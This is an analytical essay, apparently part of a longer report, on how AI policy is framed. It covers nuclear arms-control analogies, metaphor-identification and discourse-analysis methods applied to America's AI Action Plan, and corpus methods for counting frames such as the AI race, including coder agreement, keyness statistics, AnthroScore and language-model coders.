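Nuclear history includes restraint as well as an arms race. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws lessons from the Cold War about the hidden costs of building up nuclear arsenals.

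Governments needed more than an awareness of the danger to agree to these measures. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Baruch's failed plan. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a comparable agreement until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

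Inspection is the other obstacle. Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verify nuclear treaties, thinks the difficulties with AI could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues also see chips as the best place to apply controls, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But they note that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that a trained model can be copied and released, which has no real nuclear equivalent.

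Safety engineers on rival sides have sometimes helped each other. Jeffrey Ding examined American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The two sides had to work together more closely and trust each other more when the technology was more complicated, because explaining how a safeguard works may reveal secrets about the weapon. Companies or governments that want to share AI safeguards could face the same problem.

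### Which likeness carries the conclusion

Judging any of these comparisons means identifying the similarity its conclusion depends on and checking whether that similarity holds. A list of similarities or differences isn't enough. AI and the bomb are both powerful and both came out of scientific research, but the same is true of antibiotics.

The fact that the United States got the bomb first through a secret government programme is a weak argument for developing AGI the same way. The comparison depends on whether the government can control the necessary people and materials and keep the work from its rivals. It controlled the uranium in the 1940s, but private companies already have most of the leading AI researchers and chips, and secrecy failed even at Los Alamos. Putting American AGI development into a single secret programme may still be right, but the case for it has to rest on other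 grounds.

If the comparison with the bomb is to show that inspectors could verify limits on AI, then AI must also depend on a scarce input that they can find and count. This holds fairly well for training the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, but poorly for models that have already been trained and copied.

The missile gap supports a more modest conclusion, that officials should test claims about a rival's progress before they start a crash programme. This applies to AI whether or not a language model resembles a missile, because now, as in 1960, the evidence is incomplete, some of the people presenting it stand to gain from alarm, and a mistaken build-up is hard to reverse.

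## How analysts read a text closely for its frames

Two people can read the same strategy paper and disagree about whether it contains a metaphor, let alone what the metaphor does. Linguists have therefore written procedures for close reading that let others repeat the steps and find where a disagreement began.

The opening of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is short enough to test three of these procedures on. It begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the next two sentences, the plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It then calls it imperative that America and its allies win, as America won the space race.

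### Finding metaphors word by word

Metaphor researchers used to rely largely on intuition, which made their results hard to compare. To fix this, the Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, proposed the metaphor identification procedure:

1. Read the whole text to get a general understanding of it.
2. Divide it into lexical units, most of which are single words.
3. For each unit, work out what it means in this context and whether it has a more basic meaning elsewhere in present-day language. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, closer to bodily action or historically older, and they need not be the most common. If there is one, decide whether the two meanings contrast and whether people can understand the contextual meaning by comparison with the basic one.
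4. If both answers are yes, mark the unit as metaphorical.

The group's example is a newspaper sentence saying that for years the Indian politician Sonia Gandhi had "struggled" to convince Indians that she was fit to lead. The basic meaning of "struggle" is to use physical strength against someone. Here it means having trouble changing people's minds, which we can understand by comparison with a physical fight, so the word is metaphorical. The "for" in "for years" also has a more basic meaning, as in "a cup of tea for you". But the group found no way to understand a length of time by comparison with the recipient of a cup of tea, so they didn't mark "for" as metaphorical. They marked 6 of the sentence's 27 units as metaphorical.

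Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019) describe an extended version of the procedure, *MIPVU*, which also covers open comparisons. Coders mark the words that signal these comparisons, such as "like". MIPVU relies more heavily on the dictionary, and coders treat a word's numbered senses as distinct only within the same part of speech. The original procedure counts "squirrel" in "to squirrel away savings" as metaphorical because the word also names an animal, but MIPVU doesn't let coders compare the verb with the noun. MIPVU coders also keep uncertain cases, under the rule "When In Doubt, Leave It In".

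Even before looking for metaphors, coders could disagree about how many units are in the Action Plan's first sentence. It has 13 if "United States" counts as one name, but 14 under MIPVU, which splits country names of this type. The table shows how coders might classify the most interesting words.

| Word | Meaning here | More basic meaning | Metaphorical? | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
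| in ("in a race") | Taking part | Inside a space | Yes | Few coders would object |
| race | Rivalry over a technology | A contest of speed between runners | Probably | Any contest to be first is a race |
| achieve | Gain by effort | None that is clearly more concrete | No | Few coders would object |
| dominance | A commanding lead | One person or animal controlling another | Disputed | States can literally have power over others |
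| intelligence | What certain machines have | The human ability to think | Disputed | "Artificial intelligence" is just the name of the field |

The dispute over "race" is the hardest to settle. If the coders' dictionary lists "a contest of speed" and "a situation in which people compete to do something first" as separate senses, MIPVU coders would treat them as distinct. They would still have to decide whether the second sense resembles the first or only broadens it, because a word that has simply become more general isn't a metaphor. Coders who think America and China really are trying to finish first may see a broader sense, while those who doubt that there is a finish line may see a metaphor, so their opinions about AI policy can affect a decision that looks purely linguistic.

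The comparison with the space race raises a similar problem. "Just like" signals a comparison, but both races are contests between states over technology, so a coder could reasonably call it a literal historical analogy.

This procedure produces a list of words rather than a frame, and "in" counts as much as "race" on that list. Steen (2007), in *Finding Metaphor in Discourse*, treats moving from metaphorical words to the ideas behind them as a separate task. The Pragglejaz Group also doesn't claim that writers intended the metaphors it finds, or that ordinary readers would notice them.

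### Identify, interpret, explain

Critical metaphor analysis goes further than a word list. The linguist Jonathan Charteris-Black, who invented the method, argues in *Metaphor in Political Discourse* that politicians use metaphors to make one way of seeing an issue crowd out the others. The analyst first identifies the metaphors, then interprets what they have in common and what they favour or hide, and finally explains why the speaker chose them.

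Charteris-Black expects readers to disagree at the first stage about which words are metaphors. When a politician calls an achievement a "milestone", a listener who knows about the roadside stones that once marked distances will hear a metaphor, but someone who has only met the word in political speeches may not. People who have heard about "the AI race" for years could likewise stop hearing "race" as a metaphor.

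A good model for the second stage is Charteris-Black's reading of the "wind of change" that the British prime minister Harold Macmillan said was blowing through Africa. Nobody can stop the wind, so the phrase made the end of the empire seem inevitable. It also hid his government's decision not to fight to keep what was left of the empire. At the third stage, Charteris-Black explains such choices of metaphor by the speaker's knowledge and the surrounding culture, ideology and history.

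An analyst reading the Action Plan's introduction would mark "race", "win", "roadmap to victory" and the "regulatory barriers" that the country has to dismantle. Most obviously, these words present nations as runners and rules as obstacles on the track. Removing a rule then looks like clearing the way, which hides the possibility that the rule was protecting somebody. A second coder could object that "barriers" is a stock term in talk of trade and regulation and would probably have appeared without the race metaphor.

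The introduction is also inconsistent about who is ahead. In the first sentence America is racing to "achieve" dominance, but in the fourth President Trump has called on it to "retain" dominance, which implies that it already leads. One analyst might conclude that the White House wanted to convey both the urgency of trying to take the lead and the pride of already holding it. Another might point out that the fourth sentence summarises an earlier executive order, so the drafters may have carried over its wording. Both explanations fit the text, and choosing between them would require evidence about how it was written.

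### Text, production and reception, social setting

Norman Fairclough (1993), in *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse*, treats any piece of language use as three things at once: a text, an instance of people producing and interpreting text, and a piece of social practice in which some people have power over others. Fairclough aims to uncover links between language and power that the people involved may not see, and applies the method to the spread of promotional language in British universities.

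Analysts examine the text's grammar as well as its vocabulary. The White House states the race as a fact in the present tense, with no "may" or "we believe", and does not mention who started it. The introduction refers to "competitors" but never names a rival country. "It is imperative" expresses an obligation but leaves out who imposes it. The "we" who won the space race includes American readers born long after the Moon landing.

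The next step is to look at how the text was produced. Trump's science adviser, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser signed the introduction. According to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball of the White House science office was the main staff drafter. The *All-In* podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum ran the launch event, titled "Winning the AI Race". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the plan drew on more than 10,000 responses to a public request for information.

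The government also published other versions of the statement. A web page called *AI Action Plan* has "economic and security benefits" where the plan has "economic and military benefits". Another, *America's AI Action Plan*, keeps the race but drops the comparison with the space race. One coder may see "security" as a euphemism for "military" meant for a wider public, while another may say it is a broader idea that includes police work and protection against hackers.

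Fairclough also looks at how a text mixes different kinds of language, which he calls interdiscursivity. The Action Plan's introduction mixes the language of a strategy paper ("pillars", "policy goals") with that of a campaign speech ("Build, Baby, Build!").

Readers responded differently to the same opening. Axios (2025) described the plan as focused on beating China, the rival that the introduction leaves unnamed. The Hill found that outside observers generally accepted that there was a race and that winning it was important. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Vivek Chilukuri objected to the word "dominance." He saw a tension between publicly seeking dominance and wanting allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worried about depending on that technology.

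Coders are most likely to disagree about the social setting. Axios wrote that the plan gave industry a green light "all in the name of global competition". One analyst might attribute the plan's talk of a race to the influence of the technology investors who gathered at its launch. Another might point to the public consultation, or suggest that officials believed what they wrote. Analysts who use Fairclough's method look for these connections, but they still need evidence that a plausible connection is real.

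### Cyberwar, autonomous weapons and existential risk

Published studies of defence and technology writing tend to use looser methods than these. In *Putting the "War" in Cyberwar* (2012), the communication scholar Sean Lawson picked out war metaphors and comparisons with Cold War deterrence in the American public debate on cybersecurity, then considered what each implied about the threat and the response. Lawson concluded that they encouraged military answers to problems that were often closer to crime or espionage.

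In related work on "cyber-doom" scenarios, Lawson compared predictions of panic and social collapse after a cyberattack with research on blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, and found that people had generally coped better than the scenarios imply. Such evidence makes the criticism much stronger, because it can show that officials are wrong to talk about cyberattacks as war, whereas a close reading can show only that they do.

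Thomas Christian Bächle and Jascha Bareis (2022) read publicly available military AI strategies and position papers from the United States and China for "sociotechnical imaginaries", meaning shared visions of the future that a technology will bring. They focused on the term "autonomous weapons" and found that its meaning shifted with national interests, which made common rules harder to agree on.

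A Chinese position paper from 2018 listed the characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons, and one was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so a government could support a ban based on that definition and give up very little. An analyst who only counted uses of the word "autonomous" would miss this. But governments write public strategies partly for their rivals to read, so these papers are better evidence of what each state wants others to believe than of what it plans to build.

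In *Talking existential risk into being*, Salla Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) examined public statements of the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible or even inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. AI companies have helped to spread this argument. The researchers tested the statements against three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere and whether making the claim is morally right. They judged the argument deficient on all three, and warned that it could steer AI development towards the economic interests of a few.

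The three standards are useful because they separate complaints that critics often treat as one. For example, an insincere speaker can still give a true warning. But a text is poor evidence of sincerity, and discourse analysis can't establish whether a machine could surpass human intelligence. That part of the study depends on evidence about AI, which has changed a great deal since 2024.

### Sorting whole narratives with VET

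Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposes three questions for classifying a whole article rather than its words. Is the writer's attitude to AI positive or negative (valence)? How well does the writer think AI works (effectiveness)? How fast does the writer expect it to improve, spread and change society (trajectory)? The answers distinguish four narratives common in American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
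|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Analysts should classify texts rather than people, because Hype and Doom differ only in valence in the table, and a person can move between them without changing any belief about what AI can do. Morris lists essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of Hype, and both men also signed the 2023 statement on extinction that appears under Doom.

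The Action Plan's introduction, with its "new golden age of human flourishing", is clearly Hype, but the White House later complains that large organisations are adopting AI slowly. Morris counts technical progress, adoption and social impact as parts of trajectory, so a coder who didn't score them separately would miss the complaint. Morris notes a similar complication in Denial, whose supporters often say both that AI doesn't work and that people are adopting it too quickly.

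VET does not capture rivalry. If one text uses the arms-race frame to promise a golden age and another uses it to predict catastrophe, VET separates them by valence without recording that both describe a race. Its labels are also far from neutral. "Doom" and "Denial" are dysphemisms for positions whose holders would call them a warning and scepticism. Morris argues that each of the four exaggerates something, but a text's place in the table doesn't show that it exaggerates. For example, if AI is powerful, fast-moving and dangerous, an accurate article about it will be classed as Doom.

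Morris recognises that the facts matter, and uses evidence of recent progress to argue against both Denial and Normalcy. But Morris's examples are well-known books and essays that fit the categories. Morris doesn't report whether two readers would sort ordinary news stories the same way.

### Objections and safeguards

Critics of close reading often say that analysts find what they were looking for. Fairclough invites this suspicion by presenting critical discourse analysis as a resource in struggles against domination. An analyst who starts by assuming that power shapes texts will seldom conclude that it didn't. Supporters can rightly answer that a declared aim is easier to allow for than a hidden one, but readers still need some way to tell whether the analysis could have reached a different conclusion.

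The word-by-word procedures help, because coders have to make a decision about every word, including all those that do nothing for the argument. For larger frames, analysts can write a codebook before they start. An entry for the arms-race frame might be:

- Count a passage if it presents AI development as a contest between countries that one of them can win.
- Don't count companies competing for customers, or a writer quoting the frame in order to reject it.
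- Count a claim to world leadership only if the passage also mentions a rival or a prize.
- Record any passage in which one country gains from another's progress, as evidence against the frame.

Under these rules, an analyst would count "The AI race is America's to win" but not "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" by itself, though many would be tempted to include the second.

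Analysts should look for counter-examples beyond the passages that inspired the analysis. A critic who argues that the Action Plan treats all safety work as a handicap would have to account for its section on making AI systems easier to understand and control. The White House also accepts that states may pass "prudent laws" on AI. The critic might reply that these passages are less prominent than the talk of a race, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

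Another complaint is that analysts choose convenient texts. The opening of the Action Plan is one, since it fits a race, a prize and a historical analogy into three sentences. Analysts can rely on it alone for a claim about the opening, which deserves attention because journalists quoted it. But for a claim about how the Trump administration talks about AI, they should say in advance which texts they will cover, such as every White House document on AI published in a given year, and explain any omissions.

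The most serious objection to this kind of reading is that analysts infer effects on readers from wording alone. Charteris-Black writes that political metaphors activate "unconscious emotional associations", and suggests that Gordon Brown's talk of his "moral compass" may have contributed to his defeat in the 2010 British election because listeners couldn't tell whether he was a strict or a nurturing leader. But the chapter offers no evidence from voters, and Brown had also just governed through a financial crisis. The chapter does show that hostile newspapers used the metaphor against him, one of them writing that his compass had lost its bearings, so an audience can take up a politician's metaphor and still reject the message.

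One reply, in *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning*, is that discourse is a cause as well as an effect of social life. This is surely right in general, since orders and laws are made of words. But it doesn't show that a particular word had a particular effect, and experiments on metaphor have mostly found small effects. Fairclough's attention to how readers receive texts is a better reply, provided that analysts collect actual responses. The Chinese conference participant's complaint that the Action Plan's opening undercut advocates of safety is better evidence than any grammatical analysis, though it comes from only one reader.

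A second coder guards against readings peculiar to one person, especially if the two coders disagree about AI. They should work separately and record their decisions before discussing them. When six researchers from the Pragglejaz Group coded the same newspaper article, the number of words they marked as metaphorical ranged from 78 to 125, and the group found that a coder's tendency to mark many or few words persisted. Discussion usually brought the extremes closer together. But the six had worked together for five years, and people who train together can learn to make the same mistakes.

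## How frames are counted in large collections of text

To find out whether officials talk about a race more than they did five years ago, or more than journalists do, researchers have to count how often the frame appears across many texts. A close reading of the Action Plan's opening can't show this. Researchers collect a large set of texts, called a corpus, and decide what will count as the frame. People or software then label each text, and the researchers check that the labels are consistent before comparing different places or years. A decision at any of these steps can change the result.

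### Choosing the texts and defining the frame

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), one of two briefs on AI rhetoric from CSET at Georgetown University, started with 7.9 million news articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. The database it used didn't include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post, but did include services that distribute companies' press releases. One of these, PR Newswire, supplied 28 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI, while The New York Times supplied 3 per cent, so counts from this corpus partly reflect what companies say about themselves.

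The quickest way to define a frame is with search terms. Imbrie and colleagues looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" and "Sputnik". Anyone can repeat such a search exactly, but it would miss "Beijing must not get there first" and can pick up unrelated phrases. The researchers dropped "terminator" from their search for talk of killer robots because it brought in too many irrelevant articles. "Race" can also match articles about racial bias in software.

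Alternatively, people can apply a codebook, like the one for the arms-race frame in the discussion of close reading. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) repeats four tests that Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson proposed in 1997 for whether something is a frame. It must have identifiable features of content and language, journalists must commonly use it, it must be easy to tell from other frames, and people other than the researcher must be able to recognise it. Researchers compare coders because of this last test.

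### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who guess will sometimes agree, so the percentage of passages on which they agree makes them look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders look for the arms-race frame in the same 100 passages, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: frame | Second coder: no frame |
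|---|---|---|
| First coder: frame | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: no frame | 10 | 40 |

The coders agreed on 80 of the 100 passages. Each found the frame in half of the passages, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. By convention, many researchers want at least 0.6 or 0.7.

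The correction matters most when a frame is rare. Ghosh and Loustaunau's *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes software they built for the Georgetown centre to find the competition frame, which presents AI development as a contest between countries or companies. They trained it on articles that a contractor's staff had coded by hand. The contractor had a tenth of the 19,000 articles coded twice as a check. The coders agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether an article contained the frame and 87 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph did.

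Both figures are high, but few paragraphs contained the frame. There were about 13 without it for every one with it, and two coders who applied the frame at random at that rate would also agree about 87 per cent of the time. If the published figures are simple percentages, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.76 for articles and close to zero for paragraphs. The coders probably did better on paragraphs than that, because the software learned to reproduce their labels fairly well, which would have been unlikely if the labels had been random. Publishing kappa would have shown how far the coders agreed beyond chance.

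Coders can also agree on a wrong label. One of the paragraphs marked as containing the frame describes a literal contest between robots. If both coders had marked it that way, kappa would have gone up.

### Comparing how often words appear

Sometimes researchers have no particular frame in mind and want to know which words set one group of texts apart from another. For this they give each word a "keyness" score, often using a statistic called log-likelihood. Suppose that "race" appears 120 times in 100,000 words of government speeches and 60 times in 200,000 words of academic articles. (These numbers are invented too.) If both groups used the word at the same rate, we would expect the 180 occurrences to divide in proportion to length, with 60 in the speeches and 120 in the articles. The score measures how far the real counts are from the expected ones, where ln is the natural logarithm:

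log-likelihood = 2 × [120 × ln(120 ÷ 60) + 60 × ln(60 ÷ 120)] ≈ 83

If there were no real difference, a score above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20. A score of 83 is therefore strong evidence that the speeches use "race" more often.

A high score doesn't show that a word is important. With ten times as much text and the same rates, the score for "race" would be about 830, though the speeches would still use the word four times as often as the articles. Very common words can also get high scores from trivial differences. If "the" made up 6 per cent of the words in the speeches and 5.5 per cent in the articles, it would score about 29. Researchers should therefore also report the rates, which for "race" are 1.2 per thousand words in the speeches and 0.3 in the articles.

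The calculation treats each occurrence as independent, so one speaker who says "race" a hundred times can produce most of the result.

### The competition frame in the news, 2012 to 2020

*Mainframes*, CSET's first brief, published in August 2020, covered more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The number of articles that used the competition frame grew after 2012, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. The brief also recorded whether each article used the frame to explain the state of the world, used it to argue for a change, or criticised it. Most used it to explain, though a growing share argued for a change or criticised the frame.

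In the second brief, Imbrie and colleagues searched a much larger corpus for four frames. They found at least one of them in 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI.

| Frame | How it presents AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | A replacement for human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
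| Economic gold rush | A source of massive wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | Weapons that choose targets unsupervised | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

They suggested that a hardening debate among foreign-policy specialists had encouraged the wider public to see AI as a competition. The corpus only weakly supports this. Three press-release services account for 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or about 30 per cent, and these articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Since the definition includes rivalry between companies, a good part of the total may be business news rather than uses of the arms-race frame.

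The search also missed a lot. When the researchers checked a sample of 250 articles, they found six in which it had overlooked a frame. That is only 2.4 per cent, but with so many articles in the corpus it implies roughly 3,000 misses, nearly as many as the 3,207 articles the search found. (Six cases are few to go on, and the true number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000.)

The hand-coding also suggests that the search undercounts frames. Ghosh and Loustaunau report that coders found the competition frame in 649 of 9,984 articles about AI from the same news database, or 6.5 per cent, while the search found it in 1.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of articles weren't identical, but it casts doubt on the brief's finding that more than 95 per cent of AI coverage used none of the four frames. The trends are more reliable than the totals, because a search that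 misses the same proportion every year will still show whether a frame is becoming more common.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying 300,000 words of talk about AI in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Stone found that four frames, called Journey-Race, Journey, War and Building, carried "almost all the weight". The sample came from political leaders, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public, whose language is probably more figurative than that of a press release about quarterly earnings. Stone's categories also seem much broader than CSET's. Both results could be right for the texts studied, but neither shows how common the arms-race frame is today, and the CSET briefs cover only the period before ChatGPT appeared.

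### Measuring human-like language

Search terms work poorly for anthropomorphic language, because so many verbs can make a machine sound human. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, proposed a measure that needs no list of such verbs. It relies on a language model that has learned to fill in missing words. The researchers take a sentence about an AI system, blank out the system's name, and use the model to estimate how likely different pronouns are in the gap:

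AnthroScore = ln(probability of human pronouns, such as "he" or "she" ÷ probability of non-human pronouns, such as "it")

If the model gave human pronouns a probability of 0.3 and non-human ones 0.1 for the invented sentence "The chatbot struggled with the question," the ratio would be 3 and the score about 1.1. A score of zero means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a negative score means the system sounds more like a thing. A document's score is the average over its sentences. Most technical writing scores well below zero. A random sample of sentences in the study averaged −3.28, a score at which non-human pronouns are about 27 times as likely as human ones.

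To test the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences as human-like or not without seeing the scores. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.87 after two rounds. The sentences they labelled human-like were more likely to have above-average scores. The team then scored sentences in the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and in 13,719 news headlines about such papers. The abstracts' scores for human-like language rose over time. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly. In the abstracts, verbs such as "learn", "fool" and "deceive" were typical of high-scoring sentences, while "propose" and "evaluate" were typical of low-scoring ones.

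Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a simpler version, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above zero. Among 158,847 computer science abstracts, that share rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. For papers that mentioned large language models, it reached 48 per cent. This version is easier to understand, but a longer abstract is more likely to include such a sentence, so the share could rise just because researchers wrote longer abstracts.

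A bigger problem is that Cheng and colleagues' measure is sensitive to the word "think" whether the writer is saying that AI thinks or denying it. One of their own high-scoring examples begins "Large language models don't actually think", though its writer was rejecting a human-like view of AI.

The researchers also acknowledge that their language model learned from text that was already full of anthropomorphic metaphors. If that text included "it learns" thousands of times, the model may associate learning with "it", which would lower the score. They conclude that their figures are a lower bound on the amount of anthropomorphic language. That would follow if this were the only error, but misread denials raise the scores.

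### What Americans compare AI with

The studies of news and research papers count the frames professional writers use. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead asked members of the American public for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about a thousand new people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing unsuitable answers, including 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors.

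Software converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. It then sorted most of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For example, they merged a cluster about a chef combining ingredients with one about stringing ideas together, and called the result "synthesizer". Another team might have merged the 50 clusters into 15 or 25.

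The most common metaphors were tools (10 per cent), brains (10 per cent) and search engines (9 per cent). Only 57 people, or 0.5 per cent, compared AI to a thief. The share of human-like metaphors, measured with a version of AnthroScore, rose by 34 per cent over the period. The metaphors also became warmer but implied 8 per cent less competence. The researchers don't claim to know what caused these changes.

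None of the 20 groups is a race or a weapon. People who are asked how AI works will naturally describe a mechanism or a helper, so the arms-race frame may still have reached the public. More of them might have mentioned a race if they had been asked where AI is heading.

### Topics and interviews in "Method, Mind, and Morality"

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses software to find the groupings in a much larger corpus. The corpus contains 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, with the last posts dating from April 2023. The software gives each word a position in an abstract space, placing words used in similar contexts close together. It then finds a set of basic topics, called "discourse atoms", that it can combine to reconstruct those positions. The researchers looked at the words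 nearest to each topic and then named it. The topic they named "Existential Risk", for instance, was close to "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

They also interviewed 44 people who work in AI, 13 of them in both 2021 and 2023. They concluded from the interviews and the texts together that people argue about AI along three main lines. The first is whether developers should build systems from experts' rules or let them learn from data. The second is whether a system is a tool or something more like a coworker, and the third is whether development should slow down or speed up.

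The interviews support this conclusion better than the word counts do. The topics that the study calls frames include computer chips and robot vacuum cleaners, which wouldn't be frames under Entman's definition because they suggest no cause, judgement or remedy. Anthis and colleagues themselves describe the topics as building blocks. A topic named "China Rising", with words such as "geopolitical" and "tightening", shows that newspapers discussed the rivalry, but not whether they wanted America to win it or thought it was a mistake.

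One researcher coded all 49 hours of interviews. Anthis and colleagues caution against requiring agreement between coders in this sort of work, because doing so can impose the standards of a different kind of research. That is reasonable for a study meant to develop ideas, but to establish how many people in AI hold each view, the study would have needed a second coder and a representative sample rather than people recruited through LinkedIn.

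### Language models as coders

A large language model can apply a codebook to 100,000 articles for a fraction of the cost of human coders. It also uses context, so it can usually distinguish an arms race from racial bias.

To validate the software's labels, researchers have people code a random sample and compare the two sets of labels. They report recall, the share of passages marked by people that the software also marked, and precision, the share of passages marked by the software that people also marked. The best version of Ghosh and Loustaunau's system, an older kind of classifier, had a recall of 87 per cent and a precision of 76 per cent on paragraphs. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare frame, because software that never found the frame would have been right about 93 per cent of those paragraphs.

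Labels that look good can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates this risk at 50 per cent for models with around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 31 per cent for the largest models tested. The risk was no lower on tasks where human experts agreed. Using 100 human labels alone often gave the best protection against finding a difference that didn't exist, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. Adding uncorrected model labels raised that rate to between 30 and 40 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figures for the latest ones are probably lower.

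A model's mistakes can distort a comparison if they fall unevenly between groups. Suppose a set of company reports and a set of government reports each contain the arms-race frame 100 times. The model finds 95 cases in the company reports but only 80 in the government ones, because officials put it less directly. Its overall recall is a respectable 87.5 per cent, but a researcher who trusts the labels will conclude that companies use the frame about 19 per cent more than governments do, when both use it equally often. To catch this, people need to check a sample from each group.

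A language model may also share the framing under study, since it learned from the same kinds of news stories, speeches and company documents. If these often used "the AI race" as a plain description, the model may classify the phrase as neutral. Using a model to study its own developer could also create a conflict of interest. Brigitte Nerlich's use of Claude to help sort metaphors for AI seems harmless, but a study of how frankly Anthropic writes about risk shouldn't rely on Claude alone.

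Human coders also stop noticing familiar phrases, but twenty people are unlikely to have all the same blind spots, whereas a single model's blind spots affect every article it labels. Researchers can look for some of the model's blind spots by changing one detail of a passage at a time, such as swapping "American" and "Chinese", and checking whether the label changes. Comparing models from different companies is less helpful because they have probably learned from much of the same text and may share blind spots.

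### What the counts leave out

Software often takes irony literally. In the 2025 study of public metaphors, the measure of warmth rated "It grinds my gears" as warm, although the phrase means something is annoying, and gave "Shoddy thief" a positive score. A few such mistakes hardly affect an average over thousands of answers, but they could matter a lot in a study of satire or social media.

Quotation and criticism cause more trouble, because people can't easily attack a frame without repeating it. One person interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* dismissed "this coworker thing" as a marketing ploy, and a simple word search would count that as a use of the coworker frame. Similarly, a book arguing that there is no AI race might have the word "race" on nearly every page. Popular frames attract critics, so this can distort trends as well as totals. A rising count may partly reflect a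 backlash unless coders record the purpose of each use, as CSET did in its first brief.

A count also gives the same weight to a front-page headline and a press release that few people read. Researchers could adjust for audience size, but they still wouldn't know whether the words affected readers. In their experiment, Hou and colleagues found little sign that human-like wording changed people's opinions of AI, so a rise in such wording, as measured by AnthroScore, may not have changed them either.

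Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether changes in the public's frames came before changes in what federal policymakers said. Public attention to AI tended to come first. But the public had no special role in drawing policymakers' attention to ethics, and seemed to have influence only when it discussed AI's economic side. This kind of evidence can't establish that policymakers were responding to the public, because a new product might get ordinary people talking one week and senators the next, without either group influencing the other.
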